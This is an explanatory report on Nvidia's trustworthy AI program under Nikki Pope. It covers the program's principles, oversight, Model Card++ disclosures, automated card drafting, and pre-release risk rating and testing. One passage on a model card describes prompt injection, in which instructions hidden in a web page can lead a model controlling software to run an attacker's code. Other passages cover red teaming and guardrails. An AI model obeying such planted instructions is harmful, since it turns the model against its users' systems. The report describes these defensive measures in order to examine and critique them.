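# Nikki Pope and Nvidia's trustworthy AI program

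## Pope's role, the four principles and who oversees the program

Nikki Pope, a lawyer, is head of AI and Legal Ethics at Nvidia, where she leads the trustworthy AI program. Nvidia is a California company best known for its graphics processors, or GPUs, which much of the AI industry uses to train and run its models. It also builds and publishes its own AI models. The program aims to hold those models, along with the datasets and software around them, to four principles: privacy, safety and security, transparency, and nondiscrimination.

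According to Nvidia's author page for Pope, she works with business units and product teams to bring the principles into the company's models and systems. A longer company biography, *Nikki Pope*, describes her as in-house counsel and an "internal advisor to development teams building AI systems." An advisor can recommend that a team change or delay a model, but neither biography mentions a power to stop one.

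### From wrongful convictions to Nvidia

Pope earned an MBA from Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management in 1986 and held management jobs in financial services, entertainment, consumer products and web companies before she went to law school. She then spent about ten years as an attorney at the law firm Cooley. Around 2005 she joined the advisory board of the Northern California Innocence Project, which works to exonerate wrongly convicted people. She told the podcast host Niki Christoff in Tech'ed Up's *AI Mythbusting* that this led her to look at how the justice system uses technology. She left Cooley to become managing director of the High Tech Law Institute at Santa Clara University, where she studied the predictive algorithms that courts, prosecutors and police use in bail and sentencing decisions.

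A tool of this kind uses facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier arrests, to estimate how likely that person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. A judge may see the estimate when setting bail. If the police have arrested one group more often than another for the same conduct, the arrest records will overstate that group's risk, and so will the tool. Pope told Christoff that the research opened her eyes to the problems with AI, particularly for women and minorities. She also pursued her concern with wrongful conviction outside the university, co-writing a 2015 book of exonerated people's stories and co-founding The Pruno Fund, a nonprofit that helps exonerated people after their release.

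Pope was still at Santa Clara when a former partner at her old law firm, who was then at Nvidia, called to ask whether she wanted a position the company had created. She recalls that she did not know what a head of AI and Legal Ethics was but had been trying to get into Nvidia for years. She joined in the summer of 2020. Kellogg, from which she graduated, described her in a June 2024 profile as the first person to hold the post.

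The position predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so it was not a response to the public argument over chatbots. The reason for it is harder to determine, because Pope describes how the company found her but not why it was looking.

Pope began by talking to engineers, who make up most of Nvidia's workforce. She told Kellogg that she wanted to learn what processes the engineering teams already had and then add ethical considerations to them. She credits an operations course in her MBA for the approach. It is practical because engineers are more likely to follow a step in a process they already use than a separate procedure from the legal department, but it also means that much of the program's work happens inside product teams, where outsiders cannot see it.

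### The four principles

Nvidia states each principle in a sentence or two on its web page *Trustworthy AI*. Pope's early 2024 post on the company blog, *What Is Trustworthy AI?*, explains the same four with examples.

**Privacy.** AI should comply with privacy law and also meet "societal norms for personal data and information privacy." In the explainer, Pope tells developers to consider whether data is socially responsible to use as well as legal, and to check for consent before they use a person's image, voice, artistic work or health records. Her example is federated learning, which lets several hospitals train one model while each keeps its patient records on its own servers. In each round, every hospital trains a copy of the model and sends only the resulting changes in the model's internal numbers to a central server, which combines them and returns an improved model. Nvidia's federated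 learning software, FLARE, has supported projects in medical imaging and fraud detection.

**Safety and security.** Systems should "perform as intended and avoid unintended harm and malicious threats." The example is NeMo Guardrails, software that lets a company set limits on an application it has built on a language model. Topical guardrails keep a chatbot on its subject, so that a bank's assistant does not start giving medical advice. Safety guardrails limit the chatbot's language and data sources, and security guardrails protect against misuse of a model that can access other software. According to Nvidia's sustainability report for fiscal 2025, an input rail can reject a user's message, or mask sensitive data in it, before the model processes it. An output rail can block or edit the answer before the user sees it. Other rails check the documents the model retrieves and the outside tools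 it calls.

**Transparency.** Nvidia wants AI to be understandable to people, and its definition includes the instruction to "Explain, in non-technical language, how an AI system arrived at its output." One of its main tools is the model card, a short document that states a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. (Nvidia calls its extended version Model Card++.) A card describes a model in general, so it doesn't meet the definition's requirement to explain how the model arrived at a particular answer. Pope's explainer distinguishes the two, treating explainable AI (tools that show why a model made a certain prediction) as one part of transparency and acknowledging that no universal solution exists. Another of her examples, retrieval-augmented generation, comes a little closer to the definition. The model draws on an outside database and cites what it found there, so a reader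 can at least check the source.

**Nondiscrimination.** Developers should minimize bias and "give all groups an equal opportunity to benefit from AI." Pope's explainer advises them to look for patterns that suggest an algorithm is discriminatory, including cultural bias and bias from data labeling as well as racial and gender bias. Its example is that developers can generate synthetic data when the training data for a self-driving car contains few traffic accidents or scenes of extreme weather. This is an odd example of nondiscrimination because it doesn't involve groups of people. The same method could add people whom a dataset underrepresents, but the explainer doesn't mention this. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that Nvidia lists as a partner, fits the principle better. The station used recordings from its own community to build a speech recognition system for Māori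 and New Zealand English. It also keeps control of the system, and most of the credit belongs to the station.

Nvidia offers federated learning, guardrails and synthetic data to other companies. These show what customers could do with Nvidia's tools, but little about how Nvidia treats its own models. Its commitments on those are in its annual reports, where the wording has softened. In the *Corporate Responsibility Report Fiscal Year 2023*, Nvidia is "committed to delivering" models that meet the principles. In the *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2024* and the two reports after it, Nvidia will "endeavor" to deliver them. On privacy, Nvidia also promises only to comply with the law, although the principle goes further.

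Nvidia's list of the outside frameworks it consults has also changed. It has consistently named the work of the European Union's expert group on AI and Singapore's model governance framework. The White House's AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document from 2022, appears in the FY23 and FY24 reports but not in the next two.

### What the program covers

Nvidia described the program's limits most plainly in its report for fiscal year 2023, which ended on January 29, 2023. The program applies only to work "specifically authored by NVIDIA", which means its own AI models and datasets and the toolkits and frameworks it writes for programmers, both while teams build them and when they go into use. That list does not include chips or the models that other companies train on them.

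The sentence does not appear in the trustworthy AI sections of the later reports, where Nvidia writes more broadly about also building tools for its customers and partners. Offering that help does not make the program responsible for what customers build. Even on the narrow reading, the program has plenty to cover. According to Nvidia's sustainability report for fiscal 2026, the company releases nearly one new model or dataset a day on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them.

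Customers are subject to separate terms, also headed *Trustworthy AI* and last modified in June 2024. Nvidia "encourages" them to meet the legal and ethical requirements of their industry, take reasonable measures against unintended bias and harm, and inform users of a product's nature and limitations. It prohibits any use that breaks the law, and gives illegal surveillance, illegal collection of biometric data and illegal harassment as examples. The ethical clause is therefore a request, and the prohibition covers only what is already illegal. The prohibition still presumably gives Nvidia grounds to act against a customer without waiting for a prosecutor. But a police force that used an unreliable face recognition system where such systems are legal would not be in breach. Wrongful arrests caused by such systems are among the harms Pope mentions most often.

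Nvidia has other checks on customers besides the terms. In its FY23 report, it refers to due diligence on how customers use its AI products. In its reports for FY23, FY24 and FY25, it describes an interdisciplinary team that considers whether a new product could be used in conflict with the company's Human Rights Policy and recommends ways to reduce the risk. In FY25 Nvidia commissioned an independent firm to assess its human rights risks, and the assessment identified five areas, including responsible product use. In these passages Nvidia gives no example of a product it changed or a customer it turned away, so readers cannot judge how much effect the team's recommendations have.

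Pope's description of her job is wider than the FY23 scope. She told Christoff that it concerns AI generally, including which vendors Nvidia works with, which models it releases, how it trains them, and "what kinds of use cases we will and will not support or endorse." Both accounts can be true if she advises on many questions that the program does not formally govern. If so, her influence over customers' uses depends more on whether colleagues ask her and listen than on any written rule.

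### Leadership and oversight

The trustworthy AI sections of the four annual reports give the program leader's title but not her name. They also show how Nvidia's description of the program has changed.

| Report | Leader | Support | Who monitors regulation | Board oversight mentioned in the section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY23 | Head of Trustworthy AI | A cross-functional committee, and teams for each principle | Public policy team | None |
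| FY24 | Head of AI and Legal Ethics | A dedicated product team | Public policy team | Audit Committee receives periodic updates |
| FY25 | Head of AI and Legal Ethics | Dedicated product and risk teams | Public policy team | None |
| FY26 | Head of AI and Legal Ethics | Dedicated product and risk teams | Legal team, working with AI safety teams | None |

The title change between FY23 and FY24 is probably only a change of wording. Pope and Kellogg both call the job she accepted in 2020 "head of AI and legal ethics". The staffing change looks more substantial. A dedicated team suggests that some people work mainly on the program, and the later addition of a risk team suggests more attention to what can go wrong. But Nvidia gives no headcount or budget in these sections, so some of this may be relabeling.

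In FY26, Nvidia moved the job of monitoring regulation from its public policy team to its lawyers. One likely reason is that proposed rules have become law. In the same report, Nvidia says it published several general-purpose models that comply with the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

Only the FY24 report describes board-level oversight of the program, stating that the Audit Committee receives "periodic updates" on it. An audit committee is the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts and, in many companies, its major risks. "Periodic" is vaguer than the schedule Nvidia gives for cybersecurity in the FY23 report, which says its cybersecurity leaders update the same committee every quarter and present to the full board every year.

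The updates may have continued even though the FY25 and FY26 sustainability reports omit the sentence about them. A company sets out its committees' duties in their charters and in the proxy statement it sends to shareholders, and an editor may have cut the line from the later reports. Human rights questions, including those about customers' use of products, go to a different board committee, the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. A single troubling sale could therefore concern both committees, or neither might take it up.

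Oversight below the board is less well documented. Neither of Nvidia's biographies of Pope names her superior, and neither do the reports' sections on the program. Since she is in-house counsel, she probably reports through the legal department, but that is an inference. The sources also don't establish who holds the post now. Kellogg listed Pope in it in June 2024, and Nvidia's undated author page does too. The FY26 report confirms that the post exists but doesn't identify who holds it.

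Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*. That same day, Nvidia named Harvey C. Jones as its first board chair. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Jones remained chair after Huang returned.

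A week later the company announced that a new chief compliance officer would report to both Huang and the board, dropping an earlier plan for the role to report through a committee. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, presents the job as part of an effort to monitor AI chip exports more closely, after pressure from lawmakers over whether the chips were reaching China. That work is very different from reviewing models for bias or privacy, and the announcement gives no reason to think that Pope's reporting line has changed.

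Adrian Balfour, founder of the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that what matters for a compliance officer is which reporting line carries "the authority to hire, fire and determine compensation." The same applies to a head of AI ethics. Periodic updates keep directors informed about the program, but would not by themselves protect its leader if she held up a release her superiors wanted.

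## How Model Card++ works and what it discloses

The trustworthy AI program's model cards are public, unlike much of its other work, so anyone can read what Nvidia chose to disclose about a model and notice what it left out.

### The 2019 proposal

The idea came from a group of researchers, most of them then at Google. Their 2018 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues), proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model they release. People usually date the paper to 2019 because the researchers presented it at a conference that January. At the time, flaws in AI systems often became known only after affected users complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned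 women.

The proposed card has nine sections. The first two cover basic details, such as the developer and license, and the uses the developer did and did not intend. The next three cover the factors that may affect performance (such as skin type, for a face detector), the performance measures, and the test data. The last four cover the training data, the test results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

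The results section is the most demanding. Developers should report performance separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, because a model can perform well on average and still fail for some of them. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white and worked as secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in factories.

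The authors were more lenient about training data. If a developer couldn't publish the details, the authors asked only for basic information, such as the mix of groups in the data. They also didn't want the card to force companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

### What Nvidia added

Nvidia's blog post *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, last revised in October 2025, describes two additions to the model card. The first is the ++ Promise, a statement of how the company develops models. It is the same in every card, so readers can't use it to compare models. The second is a set of four subcards on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. They match the program's four principles, with bias corresponding to nondiscrimination and explainability to transparency. A subcard is usually a table of fixed questions with Nvidia's answers.

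To build the format, Nvidia started with the cards in its own model catalog and compared them with cards and templates from elsewhere, including GitHub and Hugging Face. It then ran pilots with engineers to learn what teams could report consistently. It found that teams could report more than the existing ethics section included, such as where a dataset came from and what they had done about unwanted bias. An algorithmic bias consultant, whom the post doesn't name, helped develop a way to assess bias that complies with privacy law. This is difficult because a developer who wants to compare results by race or disability needs that information about people.

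Nvidia also surveyed developers, both users of its own models and others in the industry. Of the respondents, 90% agreed that model cards are important and 70% would recommend them as they were. The post doesn't give the sample size. Respondents cared most about performance and licensing, and ranked ethical considerations third. They wanted more information about training data, particularly unwanted bias in it, and about safety and security.

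A 2024 review of the original proposal, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, raises the concern that such documents may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people whom the models might affect. Nvidia mentions no survey of the people its own models might affect, so the way it built Model Card++ does little to remove that concern.

### How far the format has spread

Nvidia dates Model Card++ to 2020, the year Pope joined. It published ten improved cards in March 2023, so the design work probably began in 2020. By FY24 Nvidia counted more than 100 models that met the standard. The count was over 500 in its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2025* and over 1,000 in its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026*.

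These are counts of documents in a certain format. Nvidia doesn't give its total number of published models with these counts, so the share without a card is unknown. A card can also apparently qualify with very little in it. The bias subcard for an older language model, Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-8B-Base-4k*, has only two fields, one on the participation of affected groups and one on measures against unwanted bias, and Nvidia answered "None" to both. It gave the same two answers in 2025 for a much larger model, *Llama-3_1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1*, and also for *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*, which screens material for harmful content. Bias could matter a good deal in that last model, because a filter that mistakes ordinary talk about a group for hate speech will block members of that group.

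Model cards across the industry often lack detail. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared public model cards with the 2019 proposal and found a substantial gap. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation less often than the section on training. It also found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers some commercial reason to write them. Both studies predate most of Nvidia's cards, so they can't show whether Model Card++ does better.

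### A worked example: Nemotron 3.5 Lightning

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of openly published language models. Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on August 11, 2026, for developers of chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using other software (Nvidia, 2026). The overview in its model card is fairly informative about training data. Nvidia reports more than 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, which it gathered between 2013 and December 2025 from automated, manual and synthetic sources. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) allows less detail than this. The subcards vary more in how much they disclose.

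Under **Explainability**, Nvidia first lists the model's task, type, output and intended users. It says these users work with "conversational AI models and image content", which is odd for a model that takes in and produces text. The card for an earlier text model, *Nemotron 3 Nano*, has the same wording, so someone probably copied it.

The field closest to Nvidia's transparency principle is "Describe how the model works". Nvidia answers that the model predicts the next word or token from the context "using multiple self-attention layers". That answer would fit almost any current language model, and it omits part of this one's design. Elsewhere in the subcard, Nvidia calls the model a hybrid of a transformer, which uses attention to compare each token with earlier ones, and Mamba2, which instead carries forward a running summary of the text.

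Like other model cards, the subcard doesn't explain particular outputs, such as why Lightning ranked one job applicant above another. No developer can yet do this fully for a large language model, so the problem is more the wording of the principle than the card.

Some answers in the subcard give little detail. Under performance metrics, Nvidia lists accuracy and throughput (how fast the model produces text) but gives no values there. It also answers "Yes" to whether the model meets Nvidia's quality standards but doesn't identify them.

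The fields on limitations and risks are much better. Nvidia warns that training the model to follow instructions makes it more susceptible to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. If the model controls other software, the attacker could run code on the victim's system. Nvidia recommends guardrails and filtering, advice a developer can act on. For Nano, Nvidia also warned that the training data contained toxic language and societal biases from the internet, which the model might amplify. The Lightning subcard lacks that warning, even though Lightning's training data includes Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

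**Bias.** One field in the explainability subcard lists the groups for which Nvidia tested whether the model delivers comparable outcomes. Nvidia answered "Not Applicable" for Nano and listed nine characteristics for Lightning, including age, disability status, religion and sexual orientation. The nine correspond to the main categories of BBQ, a bias test from New York University that Nvidia had already used on Nano, so Nvidia may have changed its answer more than its testing.

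BBQ consists of short passages with questions about the people in them. A passage might mention a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and the question is which of them had trouble with the phone. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that it's impossible to tell. A model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype.

In Lightning's bias subcard, Nvidia says it measures bias by accuracy on these ambiguous questions, but doesn't give the score. The company evidently had results by category for earlier models, because it identified the worst category for Nano and for a larger model, *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16*.

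| Bias subcard | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation by affected groups | None | None | None |
| BBQ score | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Characteristic with the worst performance | Age | Physical appearance | No such field |
| Measures against unwanted bias | None | Further training, with reference to age | Same answer as Super |
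| Language of bias testing | Not stated | English only | English only |

Nvidia may have added the training it reports for Super because of Nano's weak result on age. But by then the weakest characteristic was physical appearance, which the answer doesn't mention. Nvidia reused the answer for Lightning and left out the field that would have shown where Lightning is weakest. The field is also missing from the card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in the series.

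Another field is for the characteristic with the greatest difference in performance. On all four cards, Nvidia answers that results vary widely at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. That answer doesn't identify a characteristic. The limit to English also matters because Nvidia lists Spanish, French, German, Italian and Japanese as supported languages.

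The longest answer concerns the training data. Nvidia examined 3,000 samples from each dataset, and across most of the data, more than 85% of the samples did not explicitly mention age, gender or ethnicity. Samples that mentioned only men significantly outnumbered those that mentioned only women. This disclosure is useful and close to what the 2019 paper called for. Nvidia recommends bias audits and further training on balanced data as a remedy, but leaves both to whoever builds on the model.

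**Privacy.** Nano's privacy subcard is a detailed table in which Nvidia says that it used no personal data, that consent was therefore "Not Applicable", and that it knows the provenance of every dataset. Asked whether the data complies with people's requests to correct or remove information about them, Nvidia answers, "No, not possible with externally-sourced data." Some of the answers conflict. Nvidia marks "True" for a statement that scans detected no personally identifiable information, then explains that a scan flagged possible email addresses and phone numbers, which Nvidia removed.

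Not all the answers in the tables are reassuring. On another model's privacy subcard, Nvidia answers "Yes" when asked about the use of personal data and confirms that people can request access to their data or its deletion.

For Lightning, Nvidia replaced the table with a few short paragraphs. It now acknowledges that the training data may contain material relating to people, and says it complied with privacy law and filtered out certain categories of personal data. That acknowledgment is more believable than Nano's "No". But Nvidia removed the answers on consent, provenance and removal requests, and people who want their information deleted get only a link to its general privacy policy. The new text also refers to images and audio-video, although the overview describes the data as text. Nvidia uses similar paragraphs for Ultra, so the change may be permanent.

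**Safety and security.** Nvidia lists the model's applications, such as customer service and code generation, and answers "Not Applicable" on life-critical impact. It reports scanning the training data for harmful and illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, and restricting access to the datasets. The content filter was a model Nvidia had trained on its own content safety dataset. Nvidia also used that dataset, along with an internal one, to evaluate Lightning, so a type of harm the dataset misses could get past both the filter and much of the evaluation. The subcard contains no evaluation results. Its field for use restrictions names only the license, whereas Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to describe unsuitable uses.

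### The influence of European law

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of their training content. The EU's code of practice for these developers, dated July 10, 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form. According to Rubinlake's *Model Cards and Datasheets Adopter*, the European Commission has confirmed the code as an adequate voluntary way to comply.

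Nvidia says it updates its cards to keep up with the Act. The newer subcards have fields on what the developer did "in data acquisition or processing, if any" about identifiable biases, personal data and illegal content. Their wording closely resembles the EU form's, and the old two-field bias subcards had no such fields. The law therefore seems to have changed the bias subcard more than the nondiscrimination principle did in the years before.

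The training summary is a separate document. Nvidia has published one for Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL, a model that handles both images and text. The model went on the EU market on October 27, 2025.

### Drafting cards automatically

Longer cards for more models mean more work for engineers. Nvidia began automating that work in FY25, and says in its FY26 report that teams now use automation to help complete their cards. In a 2026 post, *How to Automate AI Model Documentation with the NVIDIA MCG Toolkit*, Nvidia describes a generator that drafts a whole card from a model's files. Oracle has added the generator to its cloud service, and other companies can apply for early access.

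The generator works in three stages. During ingestion, a user supplies a web address or uploads a file, and the software splits the contents into chunks and sorts them into documentation, configuration files and code. During extraction, it searches the chunks for passages relevant to each field, and a language model (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in the standard setup) uses them to write an answer, following Nvidia's template and style guides. The software checks the answers before accepting them, and drafts the four subcards once the overview is complete. During rendering, it turns the answers into a readable document that the user can edit.

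Nvidia tested the generator on public models and compared each field with the source documentation. Nvidia reports that the generator filled 91% of fields with meaningful content and that 76% of those completed fields were correct. If both figures apply to the same cards, a card with 100 fields would have about 69 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 9 blanks.

The accuracy figure is an average, yet it is lower than every score in the same post's results table, which range from about 80% for other developers' models to 92% for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 8B. The table covers only the overview part of the card. The generator may be less accurate on the subcards, which contain the questions about bias and privacy. That could explain the difference, but Nvidia doesn't publish separate scores for the subcards. The test also measured agreement with the documentation, so a card that repeated an error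 from it would have counted as accurate.

Nvidia then removed the documentation and ran the generator on what was left, mainly code and configuration files. Completion fell to 61% and accuracy to 28%, though Nvidia calculated this accuracy over a different set of fields, so the two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable. A drop is unsurprising, because code can show how a model runs but doesn't usually record who took part in testing it or whether people consented to the use of their data.

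According to Nvidia, the generator marks a field "not found" when it has only a low-confidence answer. This makes gaps easy to see, but about a quarter of the completed answers in the main test were still wrong, and a wrong answer looks the same as a right one. Someone who knows the model therefore has to check every completed field against the source. That would take much longer than the minute or so the generator takes, and a team in a hurry may be tempted to skip it. Nvidia describes the finished draft as "ready for review or publication", which suggests that review is optional.

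## How a model is reviewed before release

A model card comes near the end of an internal process that Nvidia describes only in outline. In its FY25 report, Nvidia lists the tools it has made for its own developers, including an automated check for legal obligations, approvals for models and datasets, outside testing software, and a dashboard that tracks progress. The FY26 list is nearly the same. Nvidia doesn't give the order of the steps, so the order below is partly an inference.

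*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail on one step, the rating of a model's risk. The paper is part of Nvidia's response to a set of voluntary US commitments, which include testing AI products before deployment. Nvidia announced its support for the commitments in 2023 (Finkle, *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*).

### Registration and data

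A team registers its model in an internal inventory, which starts an automated search for the laws that apply to the model. Nvidia developed the search tool with an outside law firm it doesn't name. Registration is a sensible point for a legal check if teams register early, because they can still change the design. Nvidia also releases so many models that lawyers would struggle to check each one by hand. But the software presumably works from what the team enters, so it could miss a law that applies if the entry is incomplete.

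The inventory and the legal check first appear in the FY25 list. Nvidia doesn't publish the number of models in the inventory. That figure would help show how many of its models lack a Model Card++.

Datasets need approval too. In the FY23 and FY24 reports, Nvidia required model and dataset approvals only before a commercial release. From FY25 it also requires them before noncommercial releases. This is a real extension, at least on paper, because people can download and misuse a research model whether or not its license allows commercial use.

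Nvidia doesn't publish its criteria for approving a dataset, so it is unclear which of the following measures are required. Nvidia said in FY23 that it assessed the data behind commercially released models for unwanted bias. Simkin and colleagues describe other work on training data, such as removing near-duplicates, since a model is more likely to memorize repeated text or images. Nvidia also filters out some material that could make misuse more likely, including known images of child sexual abuse.

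### Model risk levels

During the design phase, Nvidia gives each model a preliminary rating from MR1 (the lowest model risk) to MR5, based on its intended use, capabilities and level of autonomy. Simkin and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of examples for each level.

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, translation | Model that responds to requests | Engineers document test results |
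| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Agent with predictable behavior | Same as MR1 |
| MR3 | Healthcare, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Agent whose behavior can vary | Engineers document test results and safeguards, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defense and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and a business unit leader's approval |
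| MR5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that acts without user approval | Detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval |

A model's rating is the highest of its three scores. For example, the perception module that lets a self-driving car recognize pedestrians scores MR1 for object detection and, if it has no autonomy of its own, MR1 for autonomy. But it scores MR3 for transportation, so its rating is MR3. An average would be below 2 and would hide the main reason for concern.

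The module stays at MR3 or above even if its perception is perfect and the car has backup systems. The rating reflects the harm a failure could cause, and good engineering makes a failure less likely without making a collision less serious. If Nvidia later offered the same module for defense, the rating would rise to MR4, and the team would have to complete a detailed assessment and get a business unit leader's approval before releasing the new version.

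Under this system, some models that Pope worries about get closer scrutiny. Face recognition is a form of biometric identification, so an Nvidia face recognition model would be at least MR4 even if it were intended for use in a shop.

Frontier models get MR5 because they may have dangerous capabilities and nobody can define all their uses in advance. Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, and they say Nvidia isn't developing any. A model that only matched the best existing one would not qualify, however dangerous it was. MR5 also covers agents that act without user approval, whether or not they are frontier models.

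The table allows more than one rating for Nvidia's own Nemotron language models. A model with no intended industry scores MR1 for use, and text generation is MR2, so on that reading engineers would only have to document their test results. But an assessor could decide that a modern language model has "a wide variety of distinct capabilities", which would make it MR4 and require a leader's approval. None of the Nemotron subcard answers discussed in the previous section gives a risk level, although Simkin and colleagues say that Nvidia stores the relevant data from its risk evaluations in model cards.

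They admit that such a simple method has "some known challenges around reliability." They still consider it a better proxy for risk than a compute threshold, which triggers extra checks when the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. They have a point, because a small face recognition model takes little computation to train and can still lead to a wrongful arrest. With a compute threshold, though, two assessors with the same training records should reach the same answer. Nvidia also sells the hardware used for this computation, so it has a commercial reason to prefer other measures.

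A team can lower a model's rating by restricting its use, but not by adding ordinary safeguards. For example, it could reduce an MR5 model to MR4 by testing it under defined conditions and then using technical controls to prevent its use outside them. This would make the model safer, but it would also move the decision from a committee to the leader of a business unit, who may well want the release.

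### The detailed assessment

The preliminary rating also determines which parts of a detailed assessment are recommended and which are mandatory. At MR4 and MR5, the team must complete the assessment. The team describes how and where people will use the product, identifies and scores hazards, chooses safeguards, and then scores the remaining risk.

To find hazards, teams consult a repository that Nvidia compiled from incident databases, market data and consultation with stakeholders. A record of past incidents is less useful for a frontier model, which might do something new. For these models, Simkin and colleagues name four hazards to look for: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of people, and large-scale discrimination. They don't include loss of control, in which developers can't stop an AI system from acting against their wishes, but they do recommend limits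 on autonomy.

Each hazard gets a score between 1 and 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, start faster, or are harder to detect or predict. For example, a permanent harm scores 2 for duration and a transient one scores 0.5.

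The formula has no term for the number of people harmed, so a sudden, permanent harm to one patient can get the same score as the same harm to thousands. This may be tolerable when a team compares faults in a single product, but it is a serious weakness for hazards such as biological weapons, where much of the concern is the number of victims.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that could spread disinformation. They first score the hazard at 49. Blocking toxic prompts makes the hazard less frequent, limiting the number of requests slows its onset, and adding a hidden watermark lets others detect the model's output. These measures lower the score to 5.

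The permitted values can't produce a score of 49; the nearest possible score is 48. For these three safeguards to lower the score from 48 to 5, the probability of disinformation would have to fall from the highest of the four levels to the lowest. That would require an extremely good prompt filter, and the paper reports no test results for one. It calls the table a template, so the numbers may be only illustrative.

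The safeguards in the example also depend on who runs the model. Nvidia can filter prompts and limit requests on its own servers, but someone who downloads a model can usually run it without either safeguard. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk once a model can be downloaded. They also list withdrawing a model as a last resort, but that wouldn't remove the copies people already had. Nvidia distributes many of its models as downloads, so it has to rely mostly on checks before release to reduce their risks.

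A team repeats the assessment when, for example, it changes a component significantly or a severe hazard occurs. If the rating rises, the stricter requirements apply before the next version comes out.

### Testing

Nvidia tests its language models with both software and people. One of the main tools is garak, a free vulnerability scanner that Nvidia maintains with a community of volunteers. It is designed to find known security weaknesses and unwanted behavior quickly, and Simkin and colleagues describe it as a "highest-priority assessment" before release. It can cover far more cases than a person could, and developers can rerun it whenever a model changes.

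Content safety classifiers are models that detect harmful text. In FY25, Nvidia evaluated its models with Aegis, which combined such a classifier with a dataset and a benchmark. Aegis covered 12 critical risks, including hate, harassment and violence. By FY26, the company was using a successor from its Nemotron family. A classifier makes it practical to check very large numbers of answers, but it will miss harms that its training didn't cover.

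In human red teaming, experts try to make a model produce harmful, biased or forbidden output so that Nvidia can find failures before the public does. They also test the guardrails separately. How well this works depends heavily on who the testers are and how long they have, and Nvidia doesn't disclose either.

For high-risk models, Nvidia has added third-party tools for what it calls independent testing. It named QuantPi as one supplier in FY25 but named none in FY26. According to Simkin and colleagues, QuantPi's technology helps show where a model is weak, which an overall score can hide. Other models can add noise to the test data to test whether performance holds up. Nvidia doesn't say who runs the tools or who decides what to do about the results. If its own staff do both, the testing is less independent than an outside audit.

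The amount of testing varies with the stage of development. Simkin and colleagues say that 50% confidence could be enough to show general trends while a model is changing often, but they suggest 95% to 99% for data in a model card. That is a reasonable way to save computing time, but readers would benefit more if Nvidia then published the results. It leaves the bias scores off its Nemotron cards, as the previous section described.

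Tests for the most serious risks are less developed. According to the paper, few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks. It suggests adapting some that were built for other purposes, such as a chemistry benchmark that could help show whether a model can generate toxic compounds. These seem to be proposals rather than tests that Nvidia already runs.

### The dashboard and the power to stop a release

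Before a model is published, a dashboard measures how many of the essential steps are complete and shows a current score and a target. Nvidia has described the dashboard in every report since FY23 but has not published the steps, the target or any model's score. Nvidia also doesn't say whether a team must reach the target before publishing.

A completion score could encourage teams to finish their paperwork, and it would make a missing bias test easy to spot. But a team could get credit for running a test even if the model did badly on it. Nvidia says a model must also receive separate model and dataset approvals before release, but its annual reports don't identify who grants them.

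The AI Ethics Committee may be the body that reviews models before release. Nvidia says in its FY23 report that it piloted the committee that year, with members from engineering, business and legal. In its FY24 report, Nvidia says it piloted the committee in FY24 and adds that the committee's purpose is to advise on generative AI. The pilot may have lasted two years or restarted with a new purpose. By FY25 the committee was a standing adviser. In FY26, Nvidia also lists members from research and public policy.

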